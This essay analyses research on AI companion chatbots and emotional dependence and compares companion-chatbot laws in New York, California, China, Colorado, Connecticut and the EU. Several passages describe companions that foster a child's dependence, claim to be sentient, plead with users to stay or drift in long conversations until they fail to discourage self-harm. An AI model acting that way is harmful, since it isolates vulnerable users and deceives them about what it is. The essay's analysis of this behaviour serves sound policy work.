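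About three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a national survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In some of the other studies it cites, companion use is associated with greater loneliness. Companions might be keeping users from other people, or users might equally have turned to them because they were already lonely. Researchers can't tell which from a survey taken at one moment.

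Studies that follow the same people over time provide somewhat stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. Most heavy users were still heavy users. At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But engagement at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, and the indirect links through continued use were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

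These indirect links assume an order of events that the study couldn't confirm, because the researchers measured current chatbot use, time with other people and current well-being in the same second survey. The figures would fit a user who lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI just as well as one who turned to Character.AI first. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were also missing from that survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

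A dose-response relation means that raising the dose, with everything else unchanged, raises the effect. Data on people who choose how much to use a chatbot can't establish one, because heavy and light users also differ in other ways. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, but lonely people use it for two hours a day and people with busy social lives use it for ten minutes. A graph of loneliness against hours of use would rise steeply, but a law capping use at one hour a day would make no one less lonely.

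The same problem affects Fang and colleagues' finding that people who used the chatbot more did worse. The finding came from a randomized trial, but the trial randomized only the voice and the topic, not how much each person used the chatbot. Researchers can adjust for how lonely each person was at the start, but not easily for events during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week that leads a participant both to talk to the chatbot more and to finish the month lonelier.

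When people choose how much to use a chatbot, it can also look safer than it is. Of the 439 people Zhang and colleagues reached again, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. If some of them stopped because it was harming them, the remaining heavy users would be the ones who tolerate it best.

### Does any study support a numerical limit?

Three durations in this research could be mistaken for thresholds of harm because they are specific numbers, but each was a choice about how to run a study. Zhao and colleagues admitted people to their trial only if they used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The other two are the 14 days without AI and the five to ten minutes per conversation in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

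The evidence closest to a test of a simple daily time limit counts against one. Zhao and colleagues checked whether people who had spent more time with AI each day gained more from giving it up, and found no relation. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. The effects might build up over years of use, but early adopters also differ from latecomers in many other ways. Participants reported both their daily use and the age of their account from memory.

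Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots of differing warmth but gave everyone the same schedule of conversations, so their dose-response curve is for warmth, not amount of use. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, which seems to have put people off. Making an extremely effusive chatbot a little more restrained could therefore strengthen attachment. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to the warmth at which attachment peaks, so toning such a model down would probably weaken attachment.

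A trial that could support a time limit would assign people who already use a companion heavily to different daily limits, perhaps 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, and follow them for several months. Zhao and colleagues have shown that people will accept such restrictions for pay. Asking vulnerable people to use a companion more than they want to would be much harder to justify, so the evidence will probably have to come from reducing use. Minors would need separate trials, because the large trials recruited adults and JCOTS calls the scientific evidence on minors limited. In the meantime, a legislature can still choose a number as a precaution, but it would have to defend that number as a judgment, because these studies do not establish a specific limit.

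### Could a regulator adopt a dependence scale?

An outcome standard against emotional dependence needs some way of measuring it. Researchers have used several, which do not measure the same thing.

| Study | What it measured | Difficulty for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Questionnaires on emotional dependence and on problematic use | Relies on users' own account of themselves |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness when conversations end, feeling understood, reliance, comfort with disclosure | A useful or trusted chatbot also scores high on some of these |
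| Kirk and colleagues | Whether users chose to say goodbye at the end of the study | Politeness can produce the same behavior |
| Zhang and colleagues | How far the chatbot was part of daily life, its use as a companion, self-disclosure | Measures engagement, which may do no harm |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Signs of dependence in the text of conversations | Shows little of the user's life offline |

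Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance includes acting on the chatbot's advice and using information it gave, so a good tax assistant would score high. Observed behavior is also an imperfect measure. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye, and people were twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single conversation. But the coldest version of the chatbot also drew many goodbyes, and its users were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

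Auditors can study chat transcripts without having to question anyone. In the chats donated to their study, Nguyen and colleagues found emotional dependence alongside relational harm 25 times, making it the third most frequent co-occurrence with such harm. One participant wrote of being sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". This is good evidence of distress, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to the participant's isolation.

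*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. A regulator would count these people as harmed if it measured only dependence, but as helped if it measured only loneliness. Anderson and colleagues favor measuring longer-term outcomes, such as regret and progress toward a person's own goals, which would require contacting users again weeks or months later.

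None of these studies establishes a score above which a person is dependent in a sense the law should care about, so a regulator has little basis for adopting one of the scales as a pass mark. It could instead use one to compare versions of a product. A provider would randomly assign consenting adults to its normal companion or a more restrained version, then report the differences in dependence, loneliness and time spent with other people after a month or more. Such a comparison needs no cutoff for individual users, and Kirk and colleagues showed that with about 2,000 people it can detect differences of a few points. The regulator would have to specify the scale, the duration and the restrained version in advance, because otherwise a provider could compare its companion with one that was just as hard to leave.

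## Do reminders, time limits and memory limits address the problem?

Even without an agreed measure of dependence, a regulator can check whether a notice appears after three hours, so several of the first chatbot laws contain design rules on how often a chatbot reminds users that it is software, how long a child can use it, or what it carries over from earlier conversations. An inspector can verify most of these rules with a test account and a clock. It is much less clear that they reduce dependence or drift, and some have gaps that could let a heavy user avoid them every day.

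### Reminders by the clock

New York's rule, a single sentence in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of any interaction, though it "need not exceed once per day", and then at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions. According to the governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting carried as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the aim is to "interrupt extended use".

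California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, uses the same interval. The law's text, as reprinted by the law firm Sidley, requires a notice reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out that this duty covers only users the operator knows are minors, while New York's covers everyone. New York's reminder doesn't have to suggest a break, even to minors. Washington and Connecticut set the interval at one hour for minors.

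Five Chinese government agencies issued final rules on humanlike AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. Article 18 requires providers to remind users to watch their time whenever continuous use passes two hours (full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). If a provider finds that a user is showing signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. The timer is easy to inspect, but the notice is harder because an inspector would first have to establish which users show signs of dependence.

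The final wording is milder than the December 2025 draft, which, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, would have prompted users to take a break. But unlike the American reminder rules, Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, even by typing a keyword, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. Without such a rule, a companion could answer a break reminder by pleading with the user to stay.

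### Five hours without a reminder

New York's rule depends heavily on the word "continuing". Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law gives no test for telling a new interaction from a continued one. Suppose the teenager with the companion lives in New York and talks to it for five hours on a Saturday, in three sittings. The table shows what would happen under two readings of New York's law, and under the Chinese and new Californian rules.

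| Time of use | New York, if each return starts a new interaction | New York, if time adds up over the day | China's two-hour reminder | California's default limits for children, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00–7:45 a.m. | Opening notice at 7:00 | Opening notice at 7:00 | None | 45 minutes used |
| 4:00–5:45 p.m. | None | None | None | Session ends at 5:00 |
| 8:00–10:30 p.m. | None | Reminder at 8:30 | Reminder at 10:00 | Use ends for the day at 8:15 |

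If each return starts a new interaction, the teenager sees one notice before breakfast and never triggers the three-hour reminder. The once-a-day allowance causes this gap, because it lets an operator restart the clock at every return and still show only one opening notice a day. Without the allowance, the law would work under either reading, since each return would either start a new interaction with its own opening notice or continue the old one and keep the clock running. A related bill, also from the New York State Senate, had no such allowance and would have produced notices at 7:00, 4:00 and 8:00.

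A court might reject the reading that favors the operator, since the governor's stated aim was to interrupt extended use. The operator could answer that the legislature left the term undefined and that a gap of more than two hours is a natural place to end an interaction. Shortening the interval helps only partly, because if the clock restarts at each return, even an hourly reminder would never reach someone who chats for fifty minutes at a time.

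A legislature could avoid defining an interaction by requiring a notice with the first reply sent at least three hours after the previous notice, whatever the user did in between. The app would have to store only the time of each user's last notice. Nobody could accumulate more than three hours of use without seeing one. On the Saturday in the table, the teenager would see notices at 7:00, 4:00 and 8:00.

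### California's limits for children

California has now gone beyond reminders. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on September 10, 2026, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit users under 18 to apply four default settings:

- no persistent memory of earlier conversations, with special terms from age 16
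- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in "a single continuous usage session"
- no more than two hours a day in total with the operator's companion chatbots

Only a parent can change these settings. If no parent has linked an account to the child's, they stay as they are.

The law doesn't define a session either, so a child might close the app after an hour and reopen it a minute later. The daily limit makes this much less important, because the child would still have to stop after the second hour. But the limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app.

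Hours of use are also harder to count for text chat than for video. A teenager who sends a message every five minutes between seven and ten o'clock has been in the conversation for three hours, but may have spent less than half an hour typing and reading. An operator could defend either figure. A child could also reach the limit while describing thoughts of suicide. SB 1119 separately requires a referral to crisis services, but its time limits have no exception to keep the conversation open.

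The new law still requires usage reminders and periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI, but it sets no interval for them. It also repeals SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors. The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of its new obligations do (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The repeal has no later date, so under the text as written, California will require no timed break reminder for minors in the first half of 2027.

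The number of people the limits reach depends on age checks. An operator must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. If it treats everyone as a child, it can lift the default settings only for people it actually knows to be adults, so some adults may meet a two-hour limit meant for children. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises against age checks for all users and favors a system that flags children's accounts, together with parental controls.

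Existing research doesn't support either number. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment to warm chatbots grew in daily conversations well within California's limits. The daily limit would give the teenager in the example three hours back on Saturday. That matters if the harm comes from what the chatbot displaces, but the law can't ensure that the teenager spends those hours with friends.

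### What should a chatbot forget?

Restricting memory is a more direct way to weaken the relationship. Article 14(1)(b) of the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would, by default, bar chatbots from using in later conversations any information or analysis derived from a minor's earlier interactions. The reason given in Recital 32, Roeingh explains, is that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Under this rule, the teenager's companion could not open Tuesday's conversation by asking whether the day had been less lonely than Monday.

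Roeingh calls the difficulty a "memory paradox". A child who disclosed suicidal thoughts last night may write something today that looks harmless without that context. The proposal therefore allows reuse of earlier information when safety requires it.

Because of that exception, a provider has to keep some record and control how the chatbot uses it, since the provider cannot know in advance which remarks will matter later. OpenAI's safety notes show that a provider can keep warning signs apart from ordinary memory. An inspector could test this separation with an account for a fictional child. On the first day, the inspector would mention a dog's name and thoughts of self-harm. On the second day, the chatbot should not be able to give the dog's name, but it should take the earlier disclosure into account when responding to an ambiguous remark about "not being around next week".

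The safety exception also needs a limit. A provider could argue that loneliness is a risk to a child's safety and keep a detailed record of it, which would allow Tuesday's opening question again. A list of the risks that justify reuse would prevent this better than the word "safety" alone. SB 1119's exception is broader, because its definition of memory excludes information needed to "enable user preferences" as well as information needed for safety. That might cover both a child's preferred nickname and their favorite way of being comforted.

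For users aged 16 and 17, SB 1119 allows memory by default if the operator has effective controls against "degradation" of its safety measures. It mentions controls such as limits on multi-turn conversations and measures to stop memory from extending earlier exchanges on risky topics. This part of the law comes closest to addressing drift, but checking compliance requires testing whether the controls work, not just measuring time.

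According to a summary from Senator Markey's office, the proposed federal *Youth AI Privacy Act* would let chatbots use only recently collected data to personalize replies to minors. If the permitted period were short, a companion chatbot might lose what a child confided last month but could still use last night's disclosure or ask about yesterday's lunch. The rule would therefore limit the depth of the shared history more than the child's feeling that someone is following their life from day to day.

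There is better evidence that memory limits would reduce sycophancy than that they would reduce attachment. User profiles made chatbots more agreeable in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but access to earlier chats made little difference to participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. People could still become attached very easily to a companion chatbot with no memory.

Memory rules also share New York's problem with boundaries, because they have to separate earlier conversations from the current one, and some apps could keep a whole relationship in one continuous thread. SB 1119 partly deals with this by letting users aged 16 and over resume stored conversations as long as the operator doesn't build a lasting profile from them, which suggests that the default settings must stop younger children from resuming theirs. But when a 16-year-old resumes a conversation of several hundred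 messages, the model may receive all of them again. Moore and colleagues found that a history of that length made models more likely to fail to discourage self-harm, and that risk would remain even if the operator built no profile.

### Do reminders work?

Supporters argue that reminders interrupt attachment while it is forming. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores says people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a notice interrupts this. Liu Xiaochun, a Chinese academic interviewed by Xinhua (2026), wants systems to tell confused users that they are talking to a machine, and wants those users to spend more time with friends and family.

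The trials by Fang, Kirk, Zhao and their colleagues did not compare people who received reminders with people who didn't, so they provide only indirect evidence about this argument. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had signed up to talk to a chatbot, so they knew it was software, but many still became attached to it. If reminders help, they probably do so by interrupting the conversation, as Bores suggests, and a three-hour reminder would never interrupt a ten-minute chat.

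Three-hour sittings may be rare even among users of companion apps. The chat histories that Nguyen and colleagues collected averaged 439 messages. If people type about 40 words a minute and read about 240, an entire history of that length would take roughly two and a half hours to type and read. Pauses to think would add time, and a few users chat far more than the average, but most of these users would probably never see the notice.

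In the most serious cases, though, a three-hour reminder might well have reached some users. The 19 people in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 20,000 messages each, counting both sides. But at one turn a minute, each notice would come after 180 replies, and a user whose companion has claimed to be sentient could ask it whether the notice was true. A reminder rule should therefore also require the chatbot's answers to agree with the notice. An auditor could check this by asking the same question at different points in a long test conversation.

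A banner that the app places above the chat reaches the user but not the language model, unless the provider also adds it to the model's input, so it can't counteract drift in the chatbot's replies. New York accepts a spoken or written notice, and China accepts one in the dialogue or in a pop-up, so a provider can comply whether or not the model receives the notice. Including the notice in the model's input might help restore its intended conduct, but that would need testing.

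Reminders could also make some people feel worse. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues confided in an AI because they had no one else. For someone in that position, a notice that the companion isn't human would repeat a fact they already know and find painful. Advice to talk to friends could also hurt someone who has none. This risk is plausible but hasn't been measured, which is a reason to test the wording on lonely users before making it compulsory.

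Break prompts are instead meant to get people to stop. OpenAI introduced them voluntarily for long ChatGPT sessions and told users it would keep adjusting when and how they appear, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*. The company also said that it measures success by return visits, not session length. A prompt that ends a chat but leaves the user just as likely to return the next day would do well on that measure, but would do little about dependence that builds over months.

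Providers could answer much of this by showing reminders to a randomly chosen half of consenting adult users. They could then compare how many people in each group stop, how many return within ten minutes, and how lonely or distressed each group is a month later. A regulator could require such a trial from any provider that wants to use a different reminder interval from the one in the law.

### The case for simple rules

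Simple rules still have advantages despite these weaknesses. An inspector who registers as a 14-year-old can find out in one day whether the notifications are off and whether the chat ends after an hour. The inspector doesn't need access to private conversations or an agreed definition of dependence, and the provider can't choose a favorable way to measure the result. The provider also knows in advance exactly what it has to build. An earlier version of SB 1119, which CalMatters (2026) summarizes, would have imposed a general duty to ensure that companion chatbots pose no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. The final law leaves out that duty and keeps the specific limits.

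The more a rule burdens the people it affects, the more evidence a legislature should need to adopt it. Turning off push notifications burdens a child very little and stops the unprompted messages that draw some users back. A clear notice every few hours is also a small burden, provided that it doesn't distress people. A daily limit is a larger one, particularly for a child with nobody else to talk to, and so is losing the chatbot's memory for a student who uses the same chatbot for schoolwork. California lets parents adjust both, which is reasonable where parents are attentive. For other children, the limits set in the statute apply.

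Timers can also give regulators better evidence. China's rules require providers to include usage time and users' ages in their safety assessments, and a provider that enforces a daily limit has to record how long each child uses the chatbot. Regulators could use those records to find out how many children reach the limit and how their use changes afterwards.

It is too early to credit the reminders with any change. Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that the Chinese rules prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots, a much larger change than adding a timer. But the rules also forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and either ban could explain the companies' decision better than the two-hour reminder.

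California's default settings would prevent the teenager's companion chatbot from sending unprompted messages or asking about Monday's lunch, and would end the Saturday conversation within two hours. They would not stop the chatbot from promising on Thursday, ten minutes into a chat, that it would always be there.

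## Can a law forbid a chatbot to foster emotional dependence?

Several newer laws address messages like the companion's Thursday promise through outcome standards on emotional dependence. They forbid different things, despite their similar wording. Colorado's law covers what a chatbot writes, Connecticut's covers what it is capable of, and the European Commission's proposal covers what it is likely to do to a child. China's rules also cover what a provider does once a user shows signs of dependence.

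### Colorado's "a response"

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act on May 29, 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027. It covers chatbots open to the general public, with some exemptions. An operator that knows a user is a minor must take "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" (quoted in Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The duty also covers formulating or structuring such a response, and it applies equally to responses that simulate being cut off from support in the real world.

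Read literally, this rule applies to one response at a time. Under Colorado's general rules for reading statutes, the singular includes the plural, so a court could take "a response" to mean "responses". That reading would help against a chatbot that writes "I'd be lost without you" every night, but it would help less in the teenager's case, because none of the companion's messages clearly simulates dependence and the effect comes from the series.

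The verb "simulates" is a problem too. A chatbot simulates dependence when it pretends to need the user, but parents worry about a child who needs the chatbot, and a chatbot can cause that without any pretense. The state's draft rules on the Act use "simulates" in most places but "stimulates" once, in a passage on monitoring, probably by mistake. The difference affects what evidence an inspector would need, because simulated neediness can be found in a transcript, while stimulated dependence has to be looked for in the child.

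"Optimizing" may be the most useful word in the clause. A company that trains a model adjusts it using a very large number of replies, not just one. If the company rewarded replies that brought users back the next day, and clingy replies did well, it arguably optimized responses that simulate dependence. An inspector could then examine the training objectives instead of searching transcripts. The bill as introduced in the Colorado General Assembly lacked the word and covered only "generating a statement". The change suggests that legislators wanted to cover how operators shape replies, but the law is not yet in force and no court has ruled on it.

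One bad reply does not prove a breach. The duty is to take reasonable measures, so an operator with good safeguards can comply even if its chatbot sometimes says the wrong thing. But a spotless transcript doesn't excuse an operator that took no measures. The singular "a response" limits the required measures to individual replies, so an operator could build an excellent filter for those and argue that it had done everything the clause requires.

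### What the draft rules add

The Colorado attorney general's office, the Department of Law, filed its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* on August 11. Two of the rules deal with dependence, and they serve quite different purposes.

Rule 11.4 explains how the department would judge whether an operator's measures were reasonable. The department would consider whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in "realistic scenarios involving minors", including tests for six listed behaviors, such as encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret. It would also consider whether the safeguards still worked after model updates and new features, whether the operator monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports, and whether the operator promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

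The factor on updates is valuable because a companion relationship can outlast several versions of the model. An operator that tested its safeguards in January and replaced the model in March would have little evidence that they worked after March. But the draft doesn't say how long a "realistic scenario" must be. An operator could test all six behaviors in conversations of two or three turns, and the department would have to argue that a realistic scenario for a companion chatbot runs for weeks.

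Rule 8.2(E), which mentions emotional intensity "across sessions", helps decide which products the Act covers. It imposes no duty, so it doesn't supply the missing rule about a series of conversations. Two exemptions depend on whether a product is designed to simulate companionship or to encourage "emotionally dependent interaction". One of them, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, is for features inside another application.

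A homework app might have a built-in tutor that greets students by name and asks how yesterday's exam went. To decide whether the exemption for embedded features applies, the department would consider whether the tutor has features meant to increase emotional intensity across sessions or to keep students coming back for reassurance. An inspector would look at design documents and product experiments as well as conversations. If the tutor has such features, the Act is more likely to cover it, but the operator's duty would still be the ordinary one about "a response". A standalone companion app could not use this exemption.

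The other factors in Rule 8.2(E) include whether the operator tests and repairs its safeguards. This is an odd way to decide coverage, because an operator with strong safeguards could use them to show that its product falls outside the Act, and would then have no duty under the Act to keep them. The department could avoid this problem by deciding coverage on the product's design alone and leaving the quality of the safeguards to Rule 11.4.

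Draft Rule 13.4(A)(3), on annual reports, comes closer to addressing the pattern. Operators would have to describe how their protections for minors "account for risks that accumulate over time through continuous interaction". The department could then demand the underlying records, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them. But the draft requires only a general description on dependence, with no figures. For sexual content, operators would have to count reported incidents and state how long they took to resolve them. For suicide risk, they would have to report referrals alongside the total number of conversations.

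The department published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The revision kept the January 1 start date, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The revision also renumbered some provisions. For example, the rule on human review of automated decisions moved from 7.7 to 8.7, so the August rules on dependence have probably moved too. Their wording could also differ in the final version.

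The cover letter to the revised draft may matter more in the first year. In it, the department said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. A companion that slowly becomes a child's only confidant is unlikely to look egregious or intentional, so such a case would be a low priority unless an internal document shows that the company wanted that result.

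### Testing the list against the companion

The six behaviors in Rule 11.4 are sensible things to test for. The table compares them with the companion's messages from the teenager's first week.

| Behavior in the draft rule | Closest message from the companion |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is talking to a human | None |
| Claiming to be in a romance between an adult and a minor | None |
| Encouraging a minor to withdraw from trusted adults, or to put the chatbot before other support | Saturday's invitation to come back and talk, though it doesn't praise the teenager for skipping the party |
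| Encouraging secrecy about the conversations | None |
| Presenting itself as the child's main or preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand or care | Thursday's promise always to be there, though it makes no comparison with other people |
| Using loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the child engaged | Tuesday's "missed you", which is arguable |

So the list catches one arguable violation in a week. If the operator has the companion say "it's good to see you" instead, every message passes. The teenager would still bring each day's hurt to the companion, which would still respond warmly and ask for more the next day.

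Adding phrases to the list doesn't solve this. A language model can express the same thought in many ways, so a ban on particular words mostly changes the wording. A model grader that scores meaning would catch the paraphrases, but if it scores one message at a time, it would still pass messages that are harmful only in combination. A stricter list also does harm. "I'm here whenever you need to talk" is a kind thing to write to a child whose grandmother has just died, and a filter that blocked it to prevent dependence would make the chatbot colder when the child needed kindness.

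A filter that searches for a list of forbidden phrases also can't detect what the companion fails to say. In that first week it never suggested texting a classmate or talking to a parent. One such omission means nothing, since people often just want to be heard, but three months of them would be good evidence that the product does nothing to connect the child with anyone else. To detect this pattern, an auditor would have to find every time the child mentioned being alone and count how often the companion pointed toward other people.

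Colorado's Rule 8.2(E) mentions prompts that encourage "engagement with real-world supports" as a factor in deciding whether a product is exempt. Rule 11.4, which governs the duty itself, does not list them. Its factors are "not limited to" those listed, so the department could still consider such prompts, but operators would have less warning that it might.

Research on attachment also gives reason to doubt that a list is enough. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner increased attachment, and a companion could have that manner and still pass every test in Rule 11.4. The bill as introduced would have covered a chatbot's explicit claim to be "artificially sentient", but the draft rule lists only the suggestion that the chatbot is human.

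A list of restricted categories is still useful because it gives companies fair warning, and a chatbot that asks a child to keep secrets from a parent should fail a test without any debate about dependence. New York has now adopted a longer list in S9051B, signed on October 28, 2026, which has twelve restricted categories. How much the extra categories help against gradual harm depends more on their wording than their number. An inspector can apply a category such as "encouraging secrecy" using one transcript, but would need the history of the relationship to apply one such as "displacing other relationships over time", which would cover the teenager's companion.

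### Capability, likelihood and detection

Most of the twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require some form of "reasonable measures" to protect minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, instead bars providers from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, and it lists a broader range of these interactions than the other states' laws do.

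A capability test suits inspectors because they don't have to find an injured child or show how often the behavior occurs. If a test account for a fictional 14-year-old gets the chatbot to produce a listed interaction, the transcript proves the chatbot is capable of it. The transcript could be of a long conversation, and the word "interaction" covers a series of messages more naturally than Colorado's "response" does.

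A language model can produce almost anything if someone pushes it hard enough, so Connecticut's standard depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". It is foreseeable that an ordinary child's conversation could go wrong in the third week, but a transcript that took an expert two days of trickery to produce may not be. The provider's own test results would be strong evidence of what it could foresee, which gives it a reason not to test. Colorado creates the opposite incentive by counting testing in the operator's favor. A legislature that preferred Connecticut's standard could also require testing, so that providers gained nothing by staying ignorant.

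Article 14(1)(a) of the European Commission's KIDS Act proposal, published on September 17, 2026, is about the effect on the child. Its test, "likely to create emotional dependencies", describes the harm better than "simulates emotional dependence". It also lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt, because a likely effect is enough.

But the law or its guidance would have to say whether "likely" refers to the typical child, a vulnerable child or the whole population of users. Suppose a study of children matched Kirk and colleagues' estimate of one extra case for every 23 users of a warm chatbot, and the Commission accepted such cases as dependence. The provider would say that an outcome affecting about 4% of users is not likely. The regulator could reply that the same rate would produce more than 43,000 cases among a million children. Both would be using "likely" in an ordinary sense.

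A single transcript might show a companion chatbot simulating a relationship, but it could hardly show what such conversations usually do to children. The proposal's duties to assess and monitor risks would supply some of that evidence, because an inspector could compare the provider's risk assessment with its monitoring results. If the provider predicted little attachment but found children returning six times a day and describing the chatbot as their only friend, it would have to explain what it did about the difference. A small companion app could fall outside the monitoring duty, even though monitoring might matter most for such a product.

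The European Union's AI Act already covers manipulative AI, but it fits this kind of harm poorly. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases the system must materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For manipulative techniques, the person must also have made a decision they would not otherwise have made. A recital mentions harms that accumulate over time, so the Act does not exclude slow processes. But the teenager never makes one identifiable decision to give up their friends, and the companion's kindness is hard to call a technique. A regulator that relied on the teenager's age instead would still have to show exploitation, distortion and significant harm.

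China's rules forbid providers to induce emotional dependence and require the pop-up or similar notice once a provider finds signs of it. Of these laws, only China's treats dependence as something to notice in a particular person. An inspector would ask how the provider looks for signs of dependence, how many users it identified last month and what it then showed them.

The rule's weak point is that a provider has to display the notice only if it finds that a user is dependent. A provider with a poor detector will find few such users and have to display few notices, so the authorities have to examine the detector as well. That may be hard, since the detectors Nguyen and colleagues tried missed some signs of overreliance entirely. One transcript could show that a provider overlooked an obvious case, such as a user who wrote every night for a month that they couldn't stop, but not that the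 detection system works.

| Law or proposal | What an inspector would examine | Could one transcript show a breach? | Does the rule on dependence cover adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Safeguards, test results, monitoring and repairs | Rarely, because the duty is to take reasonable measures | No |
| Connecticut | What the chatbot can do and what the provider could foresee | It could prove capability, but foreseeability may need more | No |
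| KIDS Act proposal | Risk assessments, monitoring data and studies of children | Rarely, because the test is a likely effect | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The technique or weakness exploited, the distorted behavior and the harm | Only if it documents all of these | Yes |
| China | The system for detecting dependence and the notices shown | It could show an overlooked user or a blatant inducement | Yes |

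The last column matters because Colorado will require operators to tell adults they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal messages, but it won't protect adults from simulated dependence. If a teenager keeps the same companion until they turn 18, the operator may then remove the safeguards and leave the history of the relationship intact. Legislators have a respectable reason to limit this protection to minors, since an adult may decide that a chatbot's company is worth some dependence, and some of the people researchers call "satisfied dependents" seem to have decided that. But the evidence of attachment from large trials comes from adults, so the limit reflects a view about autonomy more than a finding that adults are safe.

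### Who decides what is reasonable?

Parents' groups in Colorado objected to the wording before the law passed, and some still do. At an event in October, members of the parent advocacy group Blue Rising asked legislators to strengthen it. Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents say phrases such as "reasonable measures" let technology companies set the standard.

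The bill's supporters answered in two ways. Sean Camacho, one of its sponsors, presented "reasonable measures" as a standard that legislators would recognize, according to The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group, pointed to a stricter phrase in the Act, "technically feasible measures". It argued that this standard doesn't defer to companies, because it depends only on whether the technology can do something, regardless of cost.

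That second answer is a good one for sexual content but probably doesn't apply to dependence. Healthier Colorado applies the standard of technical feasibility to both, as does the official summary on the Colorado General Assembly's page for the bill, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The attorney general's office reads the Act differently. Its explanation of the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, places sexual content under "technically feasible measures" in one paragraph of the Act and dependence under "reasonable measures" in the next. The bill as introduced had "reasonable measures" for both. On the office's reading, legislators strengthened the duty on sexual content and left the one on dependence unchanged.

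The draft rules widen the difference between how sexual content and dependence are treated. When judging what is technically feasible for sexual content, the department would consider whether the operator could have substantially altered the chatbot or chosen not to deploy it, and what safeguards other companies use. The rule on dependence includes neither factor. If an operator found no way to stop its companion chatbot from isolating children, that rule would not explicitly require the department to consider whether the operator could have withdrawn it.

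The attorney general can dispute a company's view of what is reasonable, and a court can make the final decision. In practice, though, the company decides first. It chooses the test scenarios, the length of the conversations and the passing score. Suppose its companion discourages contact with other people in 3% of test conversations, and new safeguards reduce that to 2%. Rule 11.4 doesn't specify whether 2% is good enough. Until someone brings a case, the company's own answer stands, which is more or less what the parents object to.

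Businesses also complain about uncertainty. At the October 26 hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the attorney general over conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw points out that a promise to focus on egregious violations doesn't bind the attorney general and that the department hasn't defined "egregious". The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the obligations apply, or a grace period or staged deadlines. If it doesn't get a binding extension, it wants the rules to include the promise, allow businesses to correct problems after notice, and treat "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors.

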